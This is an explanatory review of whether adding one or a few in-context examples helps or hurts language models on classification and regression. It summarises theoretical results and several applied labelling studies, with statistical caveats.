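With the paper's settings, a typical input favours group 1 by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, while a typical label favours group 2 by a factor of only $e \approx 2.7$ because training labels are noisy. Each example therefore multiplies the odds of group 1, the wrong group, by about 2.7. The query's own input already puts those odds at about 7 to 1. One example raises them to 20 to 1, and two raise them to 55 to 1. The correct slope is +1, so the error grows as the predicted slope moves from −0.76 with no examples to −0.90 with one and −0.96 with two.

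The error falls later because the examples also shift the slope within the wrong group. This shift is slow because the training tasks in each group are nearly identical, so the predictor gives low probability to slopes that differ much from theirs. In Lin and Lee's calculations, retrieval dominated up to 32 examples, after which the error began to fall. By their formulas, moving group 1's slope from −1 to 0 takes about 800 examples.

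Lin and Lee call this rise and fall "early ascent". Their theorem identifies the most misleading group as the one with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\|\mu_m - \mu^*\|^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\left((w_m - w^*)^\top \mu^*\right)^2 + d\,\tau_x^2\,\|w_m - w^*\|^2}{2\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\mu^*$ and $w^*$ describe the prompt's task, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the spreads of training inputs and label noise, and $\tau_x$ is the spread of the prompt's inputs. The first term measures how badly a group fits the inputs, and the second how badly it fits the labels. In the one-dimensional case the value is 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2.

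The theorem assumes that the model predicts as well as possible for its training data, that the examples have noise-free labels, and that the tasks within each group are sufficiently alike. It also assumes that relying entirely on the misleading group gives a larger error than the model makes with no examples. Under these conditions, the expected error exceeds the zero-shot error at some number of examples, one or more. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first example does the harm, and it doesn't quantify the loss.

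Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, then an English question about the colour of bananas. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. It had apparently retrieved the task of question answering instead of translation. The prompt contained no instruction, and adding "Translate into Korean" would have made this mistake far less likely.

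They also tested GPT-4 on a biased version of addition. With one example, about 64% of its answers followed ordinary addition and 2% the biased version. With 16 examples, the figures were 15% and 83%. GPT-4 clearly shifted from retrieving a familiar task to learning a new one, but this doesn't show early ascent, because the error on the biased task fell throughout.

Llama 3.3 70B's scores on AG News roughly match the predicted shape, but the choice of examples could also explain them. Retrieving the wrong skill might explain why Qwen3-235B stopped using a standard algorithm it had already learned, but Dan's experiment did not test this.

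### Correct examples with unusual wording

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested whether the content of correct examples can harm classification even when the prompt states the task. They gave models 32 labelled film reviews and an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative". They then replaced between a quarter and all of the reviews with altered versions, such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and corrected the labels to match. They left the queries unchanged.

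Accuracy fell across the model families, sometimes below the score with no examples. Across all the study's tasks, which also included logic and arithmetic problems, smaller models tended to lose more. Qiu and colleagues explain the losses in Bayesian terms, treating the examples as evidence about both the task and the kind of text to expect. A prompt full of negated praise might lead a model to reverse the sentiment of reviews that contain no negation.

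These results support the assumption in the toy case that an example's content can mislead a model that has an instruction. The explanation is hard to refute because the hypothesis a model infers from the prompt may include the task, the type of input, the important features and how to treat distractions, so almost any loss could count as a shift in one of them. The experiment also used 32 examples, and a single negated review would be much weaker evidence of a pattern.

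### Why an extra example cannot hurt on average

A Bayesian predictor whose prior is correct can't lose accuracy on average by seeing another example. It could always ignore the example and do as well as before, so using the example in the best way can't be worse. For squared error, this follows from a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \text{example})\right] = \operatorname{Var}(y) - \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{example}]\right) \le \operatorname{Var}(y).$$

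The left side is the average error that remains after seeing an example, and $\operatorname{Var}(y)$ is the error without it.

The toy case is consistent with this because the average is over all the tasks that prompts might set. Of 1,000 prompts, the prior implies that 900 set the likelier task and 100 the less likely one. Complaints like the kettle message appear as the example in 2% of the first group and 40% of the second, which gives the ratio of 20. Without examples, a model that always picks the likelier task is correct 900 times. With examples, it switches to the less likely task in the 58 prompts that contain such a complaint. The switch is a mistake in 18 of them and a correction in 40, so the model is now correct 922 times.

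A shop that only sets the right task sees just the 18 mistakes. So a model with a correct prior and perfect inference can still lose accuracy on one benchmark. Lin and Lee's theorem also concerns a single fixed task, and in their one-dimensional case that task combines inputs and answers in a way that almost never occurred in training. If examples lowered accuracy on average across all the tasks people set, weighted by how often they set them, then either the prior would be wrong for those tasks or the model would be updating it badly.

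There is separate evidence that language models update imperfectly. A Bayesian's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, which statisticians call the martingale property. In the toy case, the probability of the right task becomes 0.31 in 58 of 1,000 prompts and about 0.94 in the other 942, so the average stays at 0.90. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as sources of expert knowledge, cites 2024 work in which researchers found that language models violated this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

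### What an instruction is worth in examples

The theories so far treat the instruction, if there is one, as part of the prior. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, examined that part directly in November 2026. They give a task description two properties. Its specificity is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task if it is relevant, and its reliability $p$ is the probability that it is about the right task at all. The prior is then a mixture,

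$$p\,Q_{\text{description}} + (1-p)\,Q_0,$$

where $Q_0$ is what the model would expect without a description. They measure a description's value as the number of additional examples a predictor would need, in its place, to reach the same average error.

Their theory also uses linear regression, with five unknown slopes that each have a prior variance of 10. A description gives an estimate of every slope. If its estimates are typically within 0.1 of the truth, its precision is $c = 1/0.1^2 = 100$. When the description is certain to be relevant, the average squared error is $5/100 = 0.05$. When little is known beforehand, a predictor that has only $t$ examples has an error of about $5/(t-6)$, which reaches 0.05 at $t = 106$, so the description is worth about 106 examples.

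If the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, its value drops to about 4.7 examples. The best predictor then has to hedge by shrinking the description's estimates towards zero, and its error becomes

$$5\left[(1-p^2) \times 10 + p^2 \times 0.01\right] \approx 9.5.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which more precise estimates can't reduce. Examples help by showing whether the description is relevant, but one example is too few when there are five unknowns. The description's value rises from 4.7 to only 4.8 after one example, but to 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100.

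The same theory predicts that an example can add little to a good instruction. When the precise description is certain to be relevant, one example lowers the remaining error by only about 1%, so a model that gives the example slightly too much weight could easily lose more than it gains.

A wrong prior can also make information harmful. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts whose descriptions were always relevant, then tested them on prompts where 10% of the descriptions were irrelevant. With six or more examples, these networks did worse with the description than without it, because their predictions still followed it when the examples contradicted it.

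### Language models with and without reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models combine a description with examples correctly. They gave the models one, two or four numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next number. Each prompt also described a second bell curve from which the first curve's unknown mean was drawn, for example one centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect Bayesian predictor would rely almost entirely on such a precise description. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) over 200 tasks with descriptions of that precision.

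| Model | No reasoning, 1 number | 2 | 4 | Reasoning, 1 number | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.2 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 28.5 | 33.6 | 26.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31.5 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 32.2 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | – | – | 27.0 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
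| Perfect predictor | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

A model that ignored the listed numbers and repeated the description's mean would have an error of about 10. Without reasoning, all five models had larger errors than that after seeing a single number. In a larger run without reasoning, the weight gpt-oss-20b gave the description fell from 0.94 when the prompt listed no numbers to 0.49 when it listed one. The correct weight with one number is 0.97. OLMo 2 32B's weight on the description fell from 1.00 to 0.70.

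Here one correct example did harm because the models gave it too much weight, even though the prompt contained a precise description. The harm did not come from a misleading task or from a wrong prior, since the prompt stated the prior. The models may not overweight a labelled text, which is a very different kind of evidence from one number in a list.

With reasoning, four of the six models came very close to the perfect predictor. gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors, and Haiku 5.5 often answered without any recorded reasoning when it saw only one number. When the prompt added that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, the description was worth 5.0 examples to a perfect predictor. With reasoning, it was worth 4.8 examples to GPT-6 Sol and 5.0 to Opus 4.6, but without reasoning it was worth only about 1 to each.

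The wording had to be exact, however. When the prompt gave the mean as about 510, "give or take" 10, Haiku 5.5 repeated the stated mean in most of its replies, even when it reasoned. The shop's instruction is closer to this informal wording, because its precision and reliability aren't stated.

### What linear regression leaves out

The exact results of Lin and Lee and of Nguyen and colleagues come from linear regression, which lacks several features of text classification. Its answers are numbers on a continuous scale, not labels from a short list, so the theory cannot account for a bias towards a common word or the example's label. It also does not cover outputs that fail to parse. Squared error responds to every change in a prediction, whereas accuracy changes only when a different label becomes the most probable. If the kettle example had lowered the probability of the right task from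 0.90 to 0.60, the shop's model would probably have given the same answers.

Lin and Lee acknowledge that linear regression differs from the complex, categorical tasks in real training data. Their theory also assumes the best possible predictor for its training data, so it does not cover differences in model size. To predict which models an example will harm, the theory would have to explain how size changes the prior or the quality of inference.

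An experiment in the appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' paper is closer to the shop's problem. A company files messages in folder A or B by a hidden rule with two requirements, such as that a message must request payment and mention travel. A note in the prompt gives one requirement and names the property in the other, but not whether a message must have or lack it, which leaves two of the 60 possible rules. The models then estimate the probability that each new message goes into folder A.

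With the note alone, a perfect predictor has an average squared error of 0.125. It can classify with certainty the half of the messages that fail the stated requirement, but must give even odds on the rest. One sorted message would halve this error, because it has an even chance of revealing which of the two rules applies. An example can therefore be worth far more here than the 1% in the regression case, because it can resolve a specific uncertainty that the note leaves.

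Nguyen and colleagues tested prompts with zero, two and four sorted messages, but not one. With two, the perfect predictor had an error of 0.027 on their tasks, while GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had an error of 0.130. This was slightly worse than the perfect predictor would do with the note and no examples. With reasoning, the note was worth 9.5 examples to GPT-6 Sol and 9.9 to Haiku 5.5, out of a possible 11.4.

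## Applied labelling studies and the conditions under which examples help

Instructions for real labelling work rarely cover every borderline case. If examples help most when they settle something the instructions leave open, they should be useful in this work. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 compared prompts with and without examples on such work. Some report large gains and others large losses, but only three of the seven tested exactly one example.

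### Court opinions, trips and repairs with one example

The largest one-shot losses were on US court opinions. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had models sort sentences from Texas criminal cases into six categories: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and other. The prompts listed the categories with short definitions. On 647 test sentences, adding one example lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 47.8% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 67.4% to 54.4% for SaulLM-54B, a larger model trained on legal texts. Both drops are far larger than sampling error can explain. Facts make up 62.0% of the test sentences, so always answering "fact" would have been more accurate than either model with one example.

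How much harm label repetition could have done depends on the example's label, which Wang and colleagues don't report. In the simple model of repetition with unequal classes, the loss is $r(a - q)$, where $q$ is the share of queries that truly have the example's label. If the example was a fact, repetition could have lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score by at most 3.4 points, because facts make up a large share of the test set. If it was an analysis sentence, a class that makes up 14.2% of the test set, repeating its label on about a third of the queries would explain the whole observed loss.

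The prompts also differed in format. The zero-shot prompt specifies a list of sentences with their labels, while the prompt for examples specifies a two-line layout. When the researchers later switched to a standardised template, LLaMA-3-8B scored 65.1% with five examples instead of 50.5%, while its zero-shot score changed by less than two points. Most of the loss with five examples therefore depended on the template. The same may be true of the loss with one example, but the researchers didn't test that condition under the new template.

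Some of the drop in score may come from answers the scoring program couldn't read, rather than from wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% with every kind of prompt, which is exactly the share of "other" sentences in the test set, and the researchers mention parsing problems. The program may have recorded unreadable outputs as "other". The researchers don't report a parse-failure rate for LLaMA-3-8B.

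Zhang and Xu (2026) found a much smaller loss in *TransMode-LLM*. They turned records from a US household survey into short descriptions of a traveller and a trip, then asked models which of six modes of transport the person used. One example lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, from 57.5% to 54.0%. The scores are consistent with a test set of 200 trips, so the loss would be seven trips. If, for example, the added example spoiled twelve answers and corrected five, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.14.

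Zhang and Xu tried 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 examples and report only the best result, which here came from one example. None of the five prompts with examples beat the zero-shot prompt, so the loss is less likely to be due to chance than it would seem from the seven trips alone. Reporting the best of five results also inflates the gains elsewhere in the study. Across four models and four sample sizes, the published scores show 12 gains, three ties and this one loss, but three quarters of these comparisons seem to rest on 100 trips or fewer. Two of the gains came with one example, for GPT-4o (47.5% to 52.5%) and o3-mini (45.0% to 47.5%). Those scores are consistent with a test set of only 40 trips, in which case the gains would amount to two trips for GPT-4o and one for o3-mini.

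Whether the single example lowered o4-mini's score also depends on the measure. With the example, macro F1 rose from 0.448 to 0.465, while F1 weighted by each mode's frequency fell from 0.542 to 0.491. The model apparently did better on some of the rarer modes and worse on the common ones.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of industrial maintenance, also reports a tiny one-shot gain. It gave models a description of a machine and the sensor conditions that had triggered an alert, and asked what a technician should do. In a side experiment on 11 additional rules written by experts, one example raised the share of correct first recommendations from 41.7% to 58.3%. Those percentages correspond to 5 and 7 correct answers out of 12, so the gain is about two answers. Even if the example made no correct answers wrong, the p-value would be 0.5.

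De Silva and colleagues used no examples in their main experiments and found that large models can fail to apply a stated condition without one. They reversed the comparisons in the alerts, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose the original action 63.4% of the time.

### When the model doesn't know the output format

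An example should help a model that doesn't know what a valid answer looks like. This may explain Llama 3.1 8B's recovery on AG News and some of the small models' gains on Ukrainian news. None of the seven applied studies was designed to vary the models' knowledge of the answer format, but one shows a large gain that format can't explain.

Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, worked with transcripts of 16 people describing a picture of a cat stuck in a tree. Most of the speakers had aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. Clinicians measure how much such speech conveys by marking each word that is intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative. The models had to do the same, using a prompt that gave the criteria and described the picture. The researchers don't say how many examples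 they added. These are the results without examples and with a fixed set of them:

| Model | F1 for informative words | Recall | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 → 0.817 | 0.513 → 0.955 | 58.1% → 71.1% | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.385 → 0.782 | 0.248 → 0.832 | 47.2% → 69.4% | 0.125 → 0.270 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.549 → 0.776 | 0.437 → 0.867 | 53.7% → 67.7% | 0.134 → 0.220 |

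The scoring program could read at least 90% of the outputs in every run with these three models, so better formatting can't account for most of the increase in F1.

The increase came mainly from a change in how often the models used each label. Llama marked roughly 44% of words as informative without examples and 89% with them, as calculated from the published scores. About two thirds of the words were informative, so marking every word as informative would have given an F1 of about 0.80. Llama's 0.817 is barely better than that, and the other two models scored below it.

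Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of words on which the model and the human annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if the model gave out its labels at random, in the same proportions. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When Llama began to mark most words as informative, $p_e$ rose from about 0.48 to 0.63. Its accuracy rose too, but only by about as much as chance would predict, so kappa hardly moved. Qwen's kappa more than doubled, which means the examples did help it tell the two kinds of words apart.

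It is also unclear whether the baseline was zero-shot. Pittman and colleagues describe a worked example in the system prompt and say that all conditions shared that prompt, but they also say that the zero-shot condition had no worked examples. If the baseline contained one, the table shows the effect of adding more examples.

Phi-3-mini, the smallest model in the study with 3.8 billion weights, still performed poorly when given examples. Its F1 with the fixed examples averaged 0.242 and ranged from 0 to 0.662 depending on how the researchers split the transcripts. They attribute this to the model's size, but they had no other Phi model to compare it with.

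### When the labels follow a local convention

Some labels have meanings that only their users could know. Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) describe such a case at Amazon in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*. The task was to decide whether one concept is required for another, for instance whether mentoring a colleague requires written communication. All four annotators agreed on only 22% of 973 pairs. After long discussions, they agreed that "Required" would mean always necessary. Written communication is only sometimes necessary for mentoring, so the correct label is "Not Required".

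The researchers changed the instruction and the number of examples separately, which makes this the most informative of the seven studies on local conventions. They began with a one-sentence instruction, then added the convention and some reasoning steps, and then had an optimisation program write a longer version. The examples came with explanations written by a language model. The table gives accuracy in percent:

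| Prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 42 | 19 | 60 | 78 |
| With the convention | 42 | 42 | 80 | 85 |
| Optimised instruction | 49 | 74 | 86 | 87 |
| 3 examples | 38 | 79 | 70 | 80 |
| 10 examples | 55 | 88 | 83 | 81 |
| 50 examples | 70 | 93 | 85 | 92 |
| 200 examples | 79 | 92 | 91 | 97 |
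| 300 examples | 82 | 93 | 95 | – |

(The study emphasises F1, but its F1 scores for different instructions seem to use different kinds of average, so accuracy is safer to compare.)

Stating the convention raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 20 points without any examples, although the added reasoning steps may explain part of the gain. The best result, an F1 of 0.97, came with 200 examples and reasoning. The same model reached 0.95 with 300 examples and no reasoning.

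Itoku and colleagues found that a few examples were often worse than none. If the prompts with examples kept the optimised instruction, as they seem to have, three examples lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three of the four columns and raised it only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning needed about 200 examples to clearly exceed its score with the instruction alone. This suggests that a sentence defining "refund" is a better first step for the shop than an example of one, though the study did not test prompts with only one example.

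Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19% with the shortest instruction, probably because of a format problem. Always answering "Required" would have been right about a third of the time, and always answering "Not Required" about two thirds, so a preference for one label can't explain a score that low. The optimised instruction raised the score to 74%, so if format was the problem, the model didn't need an example to fix it.

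With ten examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83% when a model had written the explanations attached to the examples and 62% when the annotators had. But the annotators wrote explanations only while settling disagreements, so their examples may also have been harder, less typical pairs.

Travel labels in the household survey also follow a convention, under which "car" excludes vans, pickup trucks and SUVs. Zhang and Xu noticed that models tended to interpret the word more broadly. They added definitions of the modes and a three-step reasoning procedure. With these additions, GPT-4o's best score with examples rose at all four sample sizes, but o4-mini's fell at three of them. Because they added both at once, the results don't show the effect of the definitions alone.

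Even a model that has learned the convention would struggle with this task, because the descriptions give the number of vehicles in a household but not their types. That is often too little information to determine whether a shopping trip was by car or SUV. An example about a different household doesn't supply what is missing.

### When the examples come from the queries' domain

Wang and colleagues attribute their losses in accuracy to a mismatch between the examples, which described generic legal situations, and the test sentences, which used the language of Texas criminal courts. Their main evidence is the experiment with the standardised template, in which LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 67.2% without examples to 53.9% with 100.

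Most of that fall came with 60 or more examples. With 5 to 40 examples, accuracy stayed between 64.9% and 66.2%, which is 7 to 15 fewer correct answers than without examples. It dropped to 60.4% with 60 examples and 59.0% with 80. A mismatch between the examples and the queries might do serious harm only with that many examples, but the length of the prompt might also have caused the drop.

The mix of labels is another possible cause. The 100 examples consisted of 20 groups with one sentence per category, so only about a fifth of them can have been facts, compared with 62% of the test sentences. A model that matched the mix in the prompt would label too few sentences as facts. Domain mismatch remains a guess because the researchers didn't test it separately. They could have replaced the generic sentences with Texas ones while keeping the number of examples and the mix of labels the same.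 They had labelled Texas sentences available, because they also trained LLaMA-3-8B on 2,585 of them, which raised its accuracy to 85.3%.

Examples from the right domain don't always help. Zhang and Xu took their examples from the same survey as the queries, and o4-mini still lost accuracy. Itoku and colleagues used pairs from the same collection, and three of them often did harm.

Pittman and colleagues compared two ways of choosing examples from the same kind of transcript. One used a fixed set for every query, and the other chose examples separately for each short stretch of speech. They found no significant difference within any of the three usable models, but the result for Qwen2.5 7B is doubtful. In their McNemar table, the number of items that only the first method got right equals the number that only the second got right. This suggests equal accuracy, yet the model's average accuracy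 was 69.4% with the fixed set and 65.1% with the other method. Both methods used examples from the right domain, so the comparison doesn't show what examples from another domain would do.

### When the examples cover every label

Covering every label takes several examples. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, call one of their prompts "one-shot", but it contains one example for each of six teaching moves. These are ways in which teachers steer a discussion, such as repeating a pupil's words ("restating") or rephrasing them ("revoicing"). The models had to label teachers' utterances in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The table gives Cohen's kappa, measured against labels from expert annotators:

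| Model | No examples | One per move | Three per move | All in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The last column shows results for prompts with every example from the human annotators' coding manual, 3 to 13 per move. One example per move changed kappa by at most 0.01 in four of the six models and mainly helped the two with the lowest starting kappa. Three examples per move gave a higher kappa than one in every model. The one-example and three-example prompts covered the same moves, so the additional gain must have come from something else, perhaps from showing the range of utterances that count as the same move.

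The first step in the table may understate the value of examples. Vanacore and Kizilcec mention definitions of the moves when they describe the zero-shot prompt and the full-manual prompt, but not when they describe the two prompts in between. If those two lacked definitions, one example per move replaced a definition without lowering performance.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether it helps for examples to cover more categories. In the travel study, the selection method ensured that ten examples included all six modes, but o4-mini did no better with ten than with one. In the first legal experiment, SaulLM-54B recovered from 54.4% with one example to 66.3% with three and 67.7% with five. The five examples may have shown five of the six categories, but most of the recovery had already come with three, and LLaMA-3-8B reached only 50.5% with five.

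*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, October 2026) shows that examples can improve one judgement and not another in the same prompt. Seven open models were asked whether artificial bank transactions were part of money laundering and, if so, which of eight patterns they followed, such as a single account sending money to many others. The prompts contained either no examples or 12, one for each pattern and four of innocent transactions.

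On the main test set, adding examples raised macro F1 for naming the pattern in all seven models, by an average of 5.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but scores remained low, and the best model reached 18.4. Detection of laundering didn't improve consistently. Its average F1 fell by 1.6 points, and precision stayed close to 33%, the share of laundering transactions in the test set, which is the precision a model would get by flagging every transaction. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, flagged fewer transactions with examples, but the share of laundering it caught fell from 99.5% to 79.2% and its precision fell slightly, from 33.3% to 32.8%.

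A flaw in the prompts probably explains much of the poor detection. Each prompt listed a network of transactions without marking which transaction the model should judge, and in 324 of 3,753 cases that transaction wasn't in the list. Examples can show the model what a laundering pattern looks like, but not which transaction to judge. Nitarach and colleagues have since released corrected prompts but have not tested language models on them.

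The examples also took up about 30,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers ran with a limited context, gave no response in 38.7% of the cases with examples. The scoring program counted these missing responses as "innocent", which helps explain why the model's recall was 54.5% with examples and 82.9% without.

None of the seven studies varied how many categories the examples covered while keeping the number of examples fixed. The shop could do this by comparing a prompt containing four refund messages with one containing a message from each of its four categories. If the second prompt did better on the same queries, the cause would be the choice of examples rather than their number. Comparing several sets of each kind would show whether coverage or the particular messages made the difference.
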